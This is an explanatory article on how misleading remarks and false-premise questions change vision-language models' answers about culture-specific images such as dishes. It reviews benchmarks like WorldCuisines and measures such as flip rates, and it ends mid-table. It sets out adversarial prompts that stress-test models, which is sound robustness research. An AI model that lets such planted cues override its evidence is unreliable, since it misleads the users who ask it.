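# How added text and misleading questions change what vision-language models say about culturally specific images

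## What the experiments vary and how they measure a changed answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. One of its basic tasks is visual question answering, which means answering a user's question about a picture. When the picture shows a dish, garment, temple or ritual that few people outside one community know, a few added words can change the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Since 2024, several research groups have measured how often this happens.

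A single photograph is enough to show the method. Suppose it shows egg foo young, a Chinese omelette, and a user sends it with one of these four prompts:

- "What is this dish called?"
- "This dish comes from China. What is it called?"
- "I ate at a Japanese restaurant yesterday. What is this dish called?"
- "How long should I steam this chawanmushi?"

The *no-context baseline* is the model's result when it gets only the image and the plain question. The sentence about China is *helpful context* because it is true and relevant. The restaurant sentence is *misleading context* because it points to the wrong culture, though it states nothing false about the picture. Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024) paired a photograph of egg foo young with this kind of remark in *WORLDCUISINES*. The question about steaming is a *false-premise question* because it assumes that the plate holds chawanmushi, a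 Japanese egg custard. Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) wrote such questions about Indian images for *IndicVisionBench* and expected a model to reject the assumption outright. The term *adversarial framing* covers both misleading context and false-premise questions.

The two adversarial cases need different scoring methods. After the remark about the restaurant, the right answer is still "egg foo young", so a researcher can check whether the model's answer changed from the baseline. No number of minutes is right for the chawanmushi question, so the model has to correct the user.

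### How the added words reach the answer

A typical VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. The language model processes text as tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of the same form, so the language model can process the patches as tokens too (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024, *From Local Concepts to Universals*). The image and text tokens form one sequence. The language model combines information from across that sequence layer by layer, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. When researchers list the possible answers, they often need only one step. For example, *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took the option letter with the highest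 probability.

The model therefore processes the restaurant sentence in the same calculation as the image of the omelette. Training may teach it to give an irrelevant remark little weight, but nothing in its design excludes the remark. Suppose the plain question yields a probability of 0.50 for egg foo young and 0.30 for chawanmushi. If the restaurant sentence moves 0.12 from egg foo young to chawanmushi, the answer changes even though the picture is the same. If the photograph had shown a hamburger, with 0.97 on the right name, an equal shift would have left the answer unchanged. A few words can change the answer when the model recognises a picture only weakly, and many such pictures come from little-photographed cultures.

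### Culture-specific images and the places that stand in for cultures

An image is culture-specific when its main subject belongs to a particular community and is little known outside it. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders would find hard, such as the name of the pot in which an Ethiopian woman is making coffee (a jebena). Bhatia and colleagues contrast culture-specific subjects, such as the molinillo, a Mexican whisk, with universals such as breakfasts and weddings, which exist everywhere but look different from place to place.

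To build a test set, researchers need a label for each picture, and they mostly use a place or a language. Awal and colleagues used 11 countries. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) used 39 country-language pairs, which keeps questions in Javanese separate from questions in Indonesian. Faraz and colleagues used the states of India. Such labels are practical because researchers can recruit annotators by country and write the country's name into a prompt.

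Country labels are also a rough stand-in for culture. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that cultures do not follow geographic boundaries and call their own mapping a starting point. Awal and colleagues scored each annotator's answer against those of others from the same country. The score was above 80% for Iran but only 56% for Rwanda and 62% for Nigeria, and they attribute the low scores partly to cultural diversity within those two countries. In experiments on context, the country label also determines which cues count as misleading. If an image of egg foo young is labelled "China", a prompt that mentions an Indonesian restaurant counts as misleading. But Indonesian has its own name for the dish, *puyunghai*, so a sensible person might not call that prompt misleading.

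CVQA, a test set by Romero and colleagues, and CulturalVQA, by Awal and colleagues, set the pattern for this field in 2024. CVQA has more than 10,000 questions from 30 countries, and CulturalVQA has 2,378 questions. GPT-4o, the best model on both at the time, correctly answered 75.4% of CVQA questions in English and about 61% of CulturalVQA questions. Both sets mostly asked each question in one way, so these figures measure accuracy under a single wording.

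Romero and colleagues asked their questions with and without the country's name and saw little difference on average. The open model LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 49.6% with the name and 48.3% without it, while mBLIP-mT0 did slightly worse with it (31.3% against 34.1%). Awal and colleagues removed the image and gave GPT-4 the question alone, the question with the country, or the question with labels that Google Lens had extracted from the image. GPT-4 did much worse in all three cases than with the image itself, so the questions do need the picture. A year later, in *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) rephrased questions about everyday culture and found that accuracy dropped, a sign that testing one wording had not been enough.

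### Listed options and free answers

In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from listed answers. For example, the egg foo young question in Winata and colleagues' set offers Hangtown fry, zucchini slice, chawanmushi, Rolex (a Ugandan egg wrap) and egg foo young. With five options, blind guessing is right 20% of the time, so a score at this *chance level* is no evidence of knowledge. CVQA lists four options, so its chance level is 25%. A model that knew the answers to a third of CVQA's questions and guessed the rest would score 50%, which is roughly what LLaVA-1.5-7B scored.

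Listed options also help a model because it can rule out the implausible ones. When Romero and colleagues left the options out of the prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30%. They still took its answer to be whichever of the same four options it was most likely to produce, so guessing would have scored 25%.

In a fully open-ended format, the model must produce the answer itself, so lucky guesses are rare but grading is harder. For example, "fu yung hai" is a correct name for egg foo young, and "omelette" is arguably half correct. Awal and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Its grades matched human judgement on 73% to 79% of them, depending on which model had written the answers. That may be accurate enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but it is poorly suited to detecting a change of a few points between two prompts, since some of the apparent changes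 will come from the grading.

### Four measures on 100 images

Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on 100 photographs of dishes, each with five answer options. Exactly one of the four wrong options fits the restaurant mentioned in a misleading sentence. Each model answers the plain question, then the same question with that sentence added.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the plain question | 60 | 60 |
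| Right with the restaurant sentence | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 2 | 14 |
| Change in accuracy | −10 points | −10 points |
| Relative change | −17% | −17% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 40% |
| New errors that name the restaurant's cuisine | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |

The *change in accuracy* is the difference between the two scores in percentage points. The *relative change* is that difference divided by the baseline, here 10/60, or about 17%. A fall from 20% to 10% is also ten points, but it halves the number of correct answers, a relative change of 50%. Scores on open-ended questions are often that low.

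The *flip rate* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong: 12 of 60 for model A, 24 of 60 for model B. Accuracy cannot reveal this difference, because it records only the balance of the traffic in both directions:

change in accuracy = (wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) ÷ all images

Model B changed twice as many answers from right to wrong as model A did, but it made up for most of them by correcting wrong answers to other questions. Someone who asks about one particular dish is still twice as likely to have a right answer turn wrong with model B as with model A.

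The last row of the table gives the share of *cue-aligned errors*, wrong answers that match what the cue suggested. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives a formal version of this measure and of the flip rate for chest X-rays accompanied by misleading clinical notes. It takes the images that a model read correctly without notes, counts those the model gets wrong with them, and calculates how many of these new errors match the diagnosis the notes implied. Only new errors count because the notes can't have caused a mistake the model already made without them. If model B's new errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, a quarter would match the Japanese dish by chance. The table shows a quarter, so model B's answers are unstable but don't follow the cue as model A's do.

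A simple test on the flips shows that the same ten-point fall is fair evidence of harm for model A but poor evidence for model B. If the restaurant sentence made no difference to overall accuracy, harmful and helpful flips would be equally likely. A split at least as lopsided as model A's 12 to 2 would then turn up about once in 77 trials, and one at least as lopsided as model B's 24 to 14 would turn up about once in seven.

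Gains and losses also cancel in real models. In a text-only study, *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. The accuracy of Grok 4.20, run without its reasoning mode, changed by 0.1 points on one exam set, but on the tenth of the questions that suffered most, its chance of a right answer fell by 21 points on average. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models on degraded images and counts harmful and helpful flips separately. Under severe distortion, on one general test set, harmful flips came to 6.3% and helpful ones to 1.8%.

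Flip rates include some changes that would have happened anyway, because many models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question without the made-up words, estimated how much change this randomness alone would produce, and subtracted it. Other groups remove the randomness by always taking the most probable answer.

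Guessing also distorts these measures. A model that guessed at random among five options each time would have a flip rate of 80% and no change in accuracy. Molmo-E 1B, a small open model from 2024, scored 18.8% on Winata and colleagues' five-option dish questions without context and 19.6% with misleading context. This doesn't show that the model is robust, because misleading context can hardly lower accuracy that is already at chance level.

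### Changing the text and nothing else

These measures isolate the effect of the added text only if nothing else changes. If the plain question came with photographs of pizza and the restaurant sentence with photographs of egg foo young, the gap between the scores would mostly reflect the difference in food. Changing the options can also distort the comparison. If a second American dish replaced chawanmushi, no option would match the Japanese cue, and swapping zucchini slice for a dish very similar to egg foo young would make the question harder under any prompt. A fair comparison therefore keeps the picture, the options and preferably their order, and changes only the words under study. Lee and colleagues do this for each X-ray. They keep the correct finding fixed and use the same misleading diagnosis in every kind of misleading context, so they know in advance which wrong answer would match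 the cue.

Matching is also necessary for counting flips. Two separate averages are enough to calculate the change in points and the relative change, but models A and B would look identical.

Even with a matched pair, a model might change its answer because the prompt is longer, not because of what the added text says. Zhou and colleagues tested this on seven open VLMs, using captions that were irrelevant to the question. They replaced each caption with other text of the same length, either another picture's caption, the same words shuffled, or empty filler. The flip rate dropped every time, so the caption's content caused at least some of the changed answers.

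The other doubt is whether a model that answers "chawanmushi" after the restaurant sentence followed the cue or simply favours that name for any egg dish. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, separate the two by running each conflict in both directions. With dishes, one prompt would show egg foo young with text calling it chawanmushi, and the other would show chawanmushi with text calling it egg foo young. A model that follows the text gets both wrong, one that relies on the image gets both right, and one that favours a particular name gives it both times. On photographs of everyday objects and scenes, LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, followed the text in 40.9% of such pairs and gave the same answer twice in 40.6%.

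## When added text should change the answer and when it should not

It can be reasonable to change an answer because of added text. Someone who looks at a blurred photograph of a yellow egg dish and hears that the photographer ate at a Japanese restaurant has some reason to guess chawanmushi, even if the dish was egg foo young. A flip rate counts this guess as harm, along with the same guess about a sharp photograph of an omelette. Distinguishing these cases requires a standard for how much weight a remark deserves, which probability theory provides.

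### Weighing the image against the text

Suppose a dish is either egg foo young (A) or chawanmushi (B). The *odds* of A over B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Odds of 3 mean that A is three times as probable as B, or 75% against 25%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds for someone who has both the image (I) and the text (T):

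odds of A over B = prior odds × image's likelihood ratio × text's likelihood ratio

In symbols:

P(A | I, T) / P(B | I, T) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(I | A) / P(I | B)) × (P(T | A) / P(T | B))

The prior odds depend on how common the two dishes are among the photographs that users send. The image's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this image if the dish is A, divided by the probability of getting it if the dish is B. The text's likelihood ratio is calculated the same way for the user's words. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of A, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant.

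Suppose, using invented numbers, that egg foo young and chawanmushi are equally common. One photograph clearly shows a browned omelette under gravy, and another is a close-up of a yellow surface that could be either dish. With each, the user mentions eating at a Japanese restaurant yesterday. If 6 in 1,000 people who send a picture of chawanmushi would write this, but only 2 in 1,000 who send a picture of egg foo young, the remark's likelihood ratio for egg foo young over chawanmushi is 2/6, or 1/3.

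| | Clear picture | Ambiguous picture |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of egg foo young over chawanmushi | 1 | 1 |
| Image's likelihood ratio | 200 | 1.5 |
| Probability of egg foo young before the remark | 99.5% | 60% |
| Remark's likelihood ratio | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Odds after the remark | 67 | 0.5 |
| Probability of egg foo young after the remark | 98.5% | 33% |

The remark should have almost no effect on the answer for the clear picture, but it reasonably changes the answer for the ambiguous one. A ratio of 1/3 can reverse the order of the two dishes only if the odds for egg foo young were below 3 to 1 beforehand, which is a probability below 75%. A model that switches after giving egg foo young a 99% probability has treated the remark as more than 30 times as strong as it is.

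A true statement about the country is much stronger evidence. Suppose that 30 in 1,000 people with a picture of egg foo young would write "This dish comes from China", and that 1 in 1,000 with a picture of chawanmushi would write it by mistake. The statement is then 30 times as probable for egg foo young, which raises the probability that the ambiguous picture shows egg foo young from 60% to 98%. A clear image should still outweigh the statement. If the photograph were 200 times as probable for chawanmushi, the odds of egg foo young would be 30 to 200, a probability of about 13%. The model should then answer "chawanmushi" and mention that the dish is Japanese.

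Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the image and the text are independent once the dish is known. Suppose the photograph also shows a menu in Japanese. The menu and the remark both point to the same restaurant, so multiplying would count that evidence twice. The exact formula uses P(T | A, I) / P(T | B, I) for the text, which is calculated only among users who sent that same picture. When the menu is visible, this ratio is close to 1 because the remark adds almost no information.

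Experiments with misleading context also differ from ordinary use because researchers choose a restaurant that does not match the dish. The remark about the restaurant is therefore bad evidence in every test question, though similar remarks from real users may be fairly good evidence. A model that weighs remarks sensibly for real users will change some correct answers to wrong ones in such a test. These changes should occur on pictures that it barely recognised, and most of the wrong answers should match what the remark suggests. Such changes are much harder to excuse on pictures that the model had confidently recognised.

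### Why irrelevant remarks and false premises persuade

Readers infer that the photograph comes from the Japanese restaurant the user mentions, although the user never says so. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people draw such inferences because they expect speakers to be cooperative and therefore to say what is relevant. Mentioning the restaurant just before asking about a dish would be odd if the two were unrelated. Grice called an unstated conclusion of this kind an *implicature*. A speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction: "I ate at a Japanese restaurant yesterday, but this photo is from my aunt's kitchen."

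Grice's account explains why the remark's likelihood ratio is not 1. As long as people choose their remarks for relevance, a listener is right to infer something from them. But the inference is only about where the dish was served. Restaurants serve food from other countries, and the photograph is still the best evidence of what was on the plate.

A false-premise question works differently. Someone who asks "How long should I steam this chawanmushi?" takes it for granted that the dish is chawanmushi instead of asserting it. An assumption of this kind is called a *presupposition*. One sign of a presupposition is that it survives negation. "I shouldn't steam this chawanmushi" still presupposes that the dish is chawanmushi.

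The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that conversation relies on a *common ground*, the set of propositions that the participants treat as true. A presupposition is in order if it already belongs to this set. In "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), David Lewis argued that when a presupposition is missing from the common ground, listeners usually add it without comment so that the conversation can go on, unless somebody objects. This is called *accommodation*. Lewis contrasted it with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, and the score doesn't adjust to make the walk correct.

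Accommodating a presupposition is usually sensible. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", listeners accept that the sister exists because the colleague is in a better position to know. A question about a photographed dish is different, because the model has its own evidence and the user may be asking because the dish is unfamiliar. But a user who grew up with a regional dish may recognise it far better than the model does. The model should therefore treat a presupposition as testimony. In the odds formula, it has a likelihood ratio like any other text, whose strength depends on how likely the user is to be right.

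An answer of "about 15 minutes" accepts the false premise. Answering "no" to "Is this chawanmushi ready?" can also accept it, because "no" implies that the chawanmushi needs longer. A cooperative answer corrects the premise and then helps with what the user was trying to do, as in "This looks like egg foo young, which is cooked in a frying pan, not steamed. If you are making chawanmushi, steam it for about 15 minutes." If the picture is unclear, the model can name both possibilities or ask which dish it is. Later experiments measure how often models correct such premises.

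### Questions whose answer depends on the user's country

In the examples so far, the picture determined the right answer, and the country was only evidence about it. For some questions, the right answer depends on the country. If a thermometer shows 40 °C, most Americans would want the answer as 104 °F. A model that ignores where the user comes from will give many people an answer in the wrong unit.

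Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with scripted conversations about 172 images. The scripted users came from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom or the United States. In one script, a customer asks for help with a thermometer, gives a name and telephone number, and then asks for the temperature. The American and French versions differ only in the name and number, which are James and (302) 555-0182 in the American version and Antoine and 06 12 34 56 78 in the French one. Other scripts ask about distance, speed, room size or price.

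Each conversation came in six versions, with increasingly strong cues:

- the final question alone;
- a neutral conversation, with phrases such as "an online platform" where the cues would go;
- a conversation cut off after the first cue;
- a conversation cut off after the second cue;
- the full conversation with both cues;
- the neutral conversation plus "I am from" and the name of the country.

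Miao and colleagues gave the models two separate tasks, naming the user's country and answering the final question with a number and a unit. They scored only the unit in the second task. They asked for an answer that suited the user's cultural background but did not tell the model to work out the country first. People who had lived in the countries concerned chose the expected unit in 91% of the conversations they answered, so the cues were clear enough.

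In principle, the model should combine the two tasks like this:

P(answer | conversation) = sum over all countries of P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

Suppose a conversation makes it 80% probable that the user is French and 20% probable that the user is American. If French users always want Celsius and Americans always want Fahrenheit, the model should give Celsius a probability of 80%.

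Miao and colleagues compared the best models from four families (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2) and found that they were good at estimating the country but poor at using it to choose the unit. One cue raised accuracy on the country from near zero to about 80%, and two cues made it almost perfect. Accuracy on the unit was roughly 30% to 60% without cues, because models could guess a plausible unit from the picture, but it rose much more slowly as cues were added. When the user named the country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2.

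Telling the models to infer the user's background before answering raised unit accuracy to at least the level of country accuracy for the best model in each family that could reason step by step. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a sizeable gap between the two. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B explicitly connected the user's country to the unit in 97% of its written reasoning, compared with 71% for the 8B version. In the Gemma 4 family, the share rose from 3% for the smallest model to 93% for the largest. So the larger models could use the country to choose the unit, but did not do so unless prompted. The study left out the most capable commercial models, partly to save money, and they may do better.

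The models' defaults also show that they handled the two tasks separately. When Qwen3-VL-32B saw only the final question, it named the United States as the user's country 94% of the time, yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use. Prices were the exception, with Gemini giving every price in dollars when it had no cues. Even when Miao and colleagues translated the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese, Qwen3-VL-32B answered in dollars 29% of the time without cues and 5% with both.

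### Clocks and baskets of eggs

Some words have no official standard. Countries differ in when they start calling the afternoon "evening", and languages differ in how they use words like "some". Miao and colleagues asked the models to describe the time in 24 images as morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night, and the quantity in 20 images as few, some, half, most or almost all. Because there was no correct answer, the researchers measured only how often the answers changed.

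They used two kinds of *divergence score*. One takes all 45 pairs of countries and gives the share of cases in which the same conversation, with different cues, led to different answers. This score generally rose as the cues accumulated. The other compares each country's version with the neutral conversation:

| Model | Answers changed by two implicit cues | Answers changed by naming the country |
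|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

Implicit Chinese cues changed 4.5% of answers from Qwen, a Chinese model, and implicit American cues changed 6.8%. Miao and colleagues take the low Chinese figure as a sign that the model's default is close to Chinese usage. But with 132 answers per country, these percentages amount to six changed answers and nine. The margin of error for each country is about 4.3 percentage points, so the result is only weak evidence.

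Gemini's answers about one basket of eggs show why a changed answer need not mean cultural adaptation. In the neutral conversation, it called the eggs "some", and it kept that answer for an American called Michael who liked bluegrass. It switched to "half" for a Brazilian called Lucas who mentioned samba, but went back to "some" when the user said "I am from Brazil". The pattern was reversed for China, with "some" for a user with a Chinese name and music service and "half" for one who said "I am from China". If Gemini were following Brazilian or Chinese usage, the hints and the plain statement should have led to the same word.

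With ten clock images showing times from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., the first cue changed one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The second cue moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven countries. These shifts went in the same direction for nearly every country, so they do not reflect differences between the countries. Conversation length, rather than the cues, may have caused them, because the conversations that stop after one or two cues are shorter than the neutral one.

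### A country's values in words and pictures

The right answer to a question about values also depends on the country named, but it is less certain than the right unit of measurement. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) used 224 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. For each question, it kept the two answers at opposite ends of the scale, such as "agree" and "disagree". Image generators then drew a neutral scene and edited it into two pictures, one for each answer. For a question about trusting people of another nationality, the two pictures differ in the characters' body language.

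The model received the question and the name of one of 13 countries. It then chose which of the two written answers, or which of the two pictures, fitted that country better. Wang and colleagues counted the answer closer to the country's average in the survey as correct. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Correct with written answers | Correct with pictures | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
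| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 70.2% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2% | 66.6% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.7% | 62.3% | 29.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72.8% | 59.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5% | 59.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.9% | 56.7% | 38.7% |

On average, accuracy fell from 72.8% with written answers to 62.6% with pictures. For every model, more choices changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. One of the changed choices was Gemma 3's answer to a question about Brazil, which asked whether a wife who earns more than her husband is almost certain to cause problems. The model chose "disagree" when the answers were written, but chose the picture of a tense couple when they were shown as pictures.

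Unclear pictures explain only part of the fall. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to match the pictures to the written answers, the models succeeded 86.5% of the time. On the questions where a model matched the pictures correctly, it still averaged 64.9% with pictures, against 72.6% with words. The models could often recognise what a picture meant and still fail to connect it with what they had learned about the country.

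The survey answers are a rough standard, because an almost evenly divided country gets the same label as a nearly unanimous one. This seems to make little difference, since choices changed at similar rates whether the country's average was closest to the midpoint (33.3% of cases) or furthest from it (30.1%). A more serious limit is that a model could beat 50% by ignoring the country and picking the most common answer worldwide, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the country's name.

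### When the context says little about the person

Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined a more doubtful use of context. Their images show the same person in different religious, national or economic settings, such as a mosque and a synagogue. They asked models, for example, what moral values the person holds "based on the depicted religious context". They then sorted the answers into moral categories and compared how the settings ranked with how the matching groups ranked in two large surveys. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

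To compare images with text, Howard and colleagues replaced the image with a written description of the setting, such as "a person in a Christian church". For Qwen2.5-VL, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.04 for religion and from 0.33 to −0.02 for income, so most of the useful information had come from the image. For nationality, three of the four models with usable answers matched one of the surveys, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, more closely when given only the country's name. Gemma 3, for instance, rose from 0.43 to 0.57.

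Howard and colleagues conclude that the text matters most for nationality, but their evidence is mixed. When compared against the World Values Survey, LLaVA-v1.6 did better with the image than without it (0.50 against 0.20), and so did Molmo-7B (0.45 against 0.06). However, the survey covered only five of their eight countries, and the text-only test had just nine answers per setting from each model.

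The prompt's wording affected how much the models used the setting. Howard and colleagues compared the lists of values that a model gave for the same person in different settings, and scored the difference from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common). When they removed the phrase about the religious context from the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL's score for ethical values fell from 0.60 to 0.23. The phrase had encouraged the model to treat the building as evidence about the person's ethics.

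When a question encourages a model to infer someone's values from their surroundings, it isn't clear that the model should do so, even if its answers agree with a survey. An average for Moroccans or for Hindus is a poor guide to the values of one person in a photograph. The question also assumes that such an inference is possible, and a cooperative answer could reject that assumption. Gemma-4-31B rejected it in over 90% of cases for each type of setting, while the six models in the main comparison refused at most 27% of the time. Howard and colleagues accept that refusing may be the better response, and they use the surveys only to diagnose how models treat groups.

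A model can therefore follow added text too little or too much. A model that ignored all added text would have a flip rate of zero on restaurant remarks, but it would also give Celsius to users who had said they were American. Accepting every word would correct the units but would also lead the model to explain how to steam an omelette. Training against one error could make the other worse, so a fair test needs both questions where the text should change the answer and questions where it should not.

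## The same kind of question with no location, the right location and a misleading one

WorldCuisines, the test set behind the egg foo young example, has questions with helpful context, with misleading context and with none. Winata and colleagues released it in October 2024 and ran 18 models on it, all from that year. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The design is still worth examining because later work reuses the questions, and because some of the score drops that look like the effect of misleading context may have other causes.

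### Building the questions

Winata and colleagues started from Wikipedia's lists of dishes and kept those that are a speciality of some culture and have their own English Wikipedia page. They dropped generic foods such as ice cream. This left 2,414 dishes from 189 countries, with 6,045 photographs. Coverage is uneven, with 216 dishes for the United States and one each for Rwanda and Madagascar. Annotators recorded each dish's countries, its cuisine, a broad category (such as bread) and a narrow one (such as flatbread). They also wrote a short description of each dish that does not reveal its name or origin.

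The annotators removed photographs that were blurry, dark or cluttered with other food, so poor image quality is less likely to explain why a model relies on a remark in the question over the picture. Even a sharp photograph of a dumpling, however, may fit many kinds of dumpling.

The team wrote the questions and contexts in English, and translators put them into 30 languages and dialects, counting the formal and casual forms of some languages separately. The no-context question asks for the dish's name. A typical question with helpful context is "What is the common name for this dish in Brazil?", beside a photograph of coxinha, a Brazilian snack. A misleading question pairs a photograph of eggs Benedict with a remark about lunch at a Korean restaurant. For each condition, the large test set has 500 different questions and the small one has 100, which makes 15,000 and 3,000 across all 30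 languages and dialects.

To choose the four wrong options, Winata and colleagues compared texts, not pictures:

1. A language model turned each dish's name and description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. For the dish in question, they listed the 15 dishes with the most similar embeddings in the same narrow category, the 15 most similar in the same broad category, and the 15 most similar in the whole collection.
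3. They took two "difficult" options from the first list, one "medium" option from the second and one "easy" option from the third.

The "easy" label is doubtful because the 15 closest dishes in the whole collection must be at least as close, rank for rank, as the 15 closest in any one category. The "easy" option can therefore have the most similar description of all four. It is easier only if a dish from another category looks different.

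### The egg foo young question in two formats

In the full egg foo young question, the user mentions a nice lunch at a Japanese restaurant "yesterday" and then asks about a dish they are about to eat "now". Read literally, the remark is about a different meal, so it is a weak cue.

The Japanese custard chawanmushi is one of the five options because its text resembles that of egg foo young. The selection procedure ignores the restaurant, so the option matches the remark by coincidence. As a result, a model that follows the cue has an obvious wrong answer to pick, which many other questions do not offer.

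When Winata and colleagues found no local name for a dish, they kept the English name in the translation. In the Japanese version, only chawanmushi and egg foo young are written in Japanese characters, while Hangtown fry, zucchini slice and Rolex stay in the Latin alphabet. Anyone who guessed that the answer was in Japanese characters would have only two options left, the right one and the one that fits the restaurant.

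The open-ended version has the same remark and question but no answer options. Winata and colleagues compared the model's answer with a list of accepted names that includes translations, so "fu yung hai" counts as correct even if the question was in English. A vaguer answer such as "omelette" counts only if it is on the list.

### Scores in the three conditions

With multiple choice, all 18 models scored higher with the right location than with none, and 16 scored lower with a misleading one. These are the results for eight of them on the large test set, in per cent, with changes from the no-context baseline in percentage points:

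| Multiple choice | No context | Helpful | Misleading | Change, helpful | Change, misleading | Relative change, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.45 | 91.57 | 82.29 | +3.1 | −6.2 | −7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.69 | 82.92 | 63.96 | +5.2 | −13.7 | −18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.05 | 80.97 | 69.13 | +3.9 | −7.9 | −10% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 74.19 | 80.79 | 62.43 | +6.6 | −11.8 | −16% |
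| GPT-4o mini | 72.80 | 81.65 | 57.76 | +8.9 | −15.0 | −21% |
| NVLM-D 72B | 69.82 | 78.93 | 52.12 | +9.1 | −17.7 | −25% |
| Pixtral 12B | 56.65 | 70.69 | 52.12 | +14.0 | −4.5 | −8% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 41.65 | 42.29 | 39.69 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −5% |

Without options, the same models did far worse in every condition:

| Open-ended | No context | Helpful | Misleading | Change, helpful | Change, misleading | Relative change, misleading |
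|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.88 | 37.51 | 14.79 | +15.6 | −7.1 | −32% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 16.93 | 23.60 | 10.87 | +6.7 | −6.1 | −36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.81 | 15.16 | 6.46 | +2.4 | −6.4 | −50% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 12.67 | 21.31 | 8.37 | +8.6 | −4.3 | −34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.28 | 20.87 | 5.72 | +10.6 | −4.6 | −44% |
| NVLM-D 72B | 4.71 | 10.29 | 2.89 | +5.6 | −1.8 | −39% |
| Pixtral 12B | 1.22 | 2.94 | 1.09 | +1.7 | −0.1 | −11% |
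| Qwen2-VL 2B | 7.98 | 8.13 | 6.74 | +0.2 | −1.2 | −16% |

GPT-4o's score fell by a similar number of points in the multiple-choice and open-ended formats, but in the open-ended format the drop was nearly a third of its correct answers. A list of options limits how much a remark about location can mislead a model, because usually few or none of the listed dishes come from the place mentioned. Without the list, the model can name any Japanese dish.

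The right location also helped GPT-4o much more with open-ended questions than with multiple-choice ones, where the options already rule out most of the world's dishes and a country's name adds less. Part of the gain may also come from the wording, since "What is this dish called?" invites a general answer like "fried dumpling", while asking what it is called in Brazil makes clear that the user wants the local word.

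How vulnerable a model looks to misleading context can depend on the question format. Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored about 77% in multiple choice without context, and misleading context lowered Llama's score by almost six points more than Gemini's. In the open-ended format, misleading context made Gemini lose half of its correct answers and Llama about a third. Pixtral's multiple-choice results are closest to what a user would want, since its score rose a lot with the right location and fell only a little with the wrong one.

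The open-ended scores do not distinguish near misses from other wrong answers. Winata and colleagues also used BERTScore, which gives credit for similar wording by comparing the embeddings of the answer and the accepted name. But Molmo-E 1B, which got almost no names right, still scored 81.2, against 85.0 for GPT-4o, and misleading context changed GPT-4o's score by only about one point. These differences are so small that it is hard to tell a good guess from a bad one using BERTScore.

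### Small falls at the bottom of the scale

The weakest models barely fell in multiple choice, because they had little to lose. Suppose a model recognises a share *k* of the dishes and guesses among five options on the rest. Then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 5

LLaVA-1.6 7B scored 34.6% without context, which corresponds to recognising about 18% of the dishes. If misleading remarks stopped it from recognising a fifth of those, it would have to guess and would get a fifth of the guesses right, so its score would drop by only 2.9 points. The same proportional loss would lower GPT-4o's score, which corresponds to recognising 86% of the dishes, by 13.7 points. LLaVA's actual score rose by 0.3 points, which is no evidence either way.

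Applying the formula to both conditions makes the worst result look worse. NVLM-D's estimated share of recognised dishes fell from 62% to 40%, a loss of more than a third, while GPT-4o's fell by 9%.

Guessing does not explain why larger open models lost more than smaller ones from the same family. Winata and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with size. So does the damage from misleading context:

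| Multiple choice | Fall in points | Share of recognised dishes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 2.0 | 9% |
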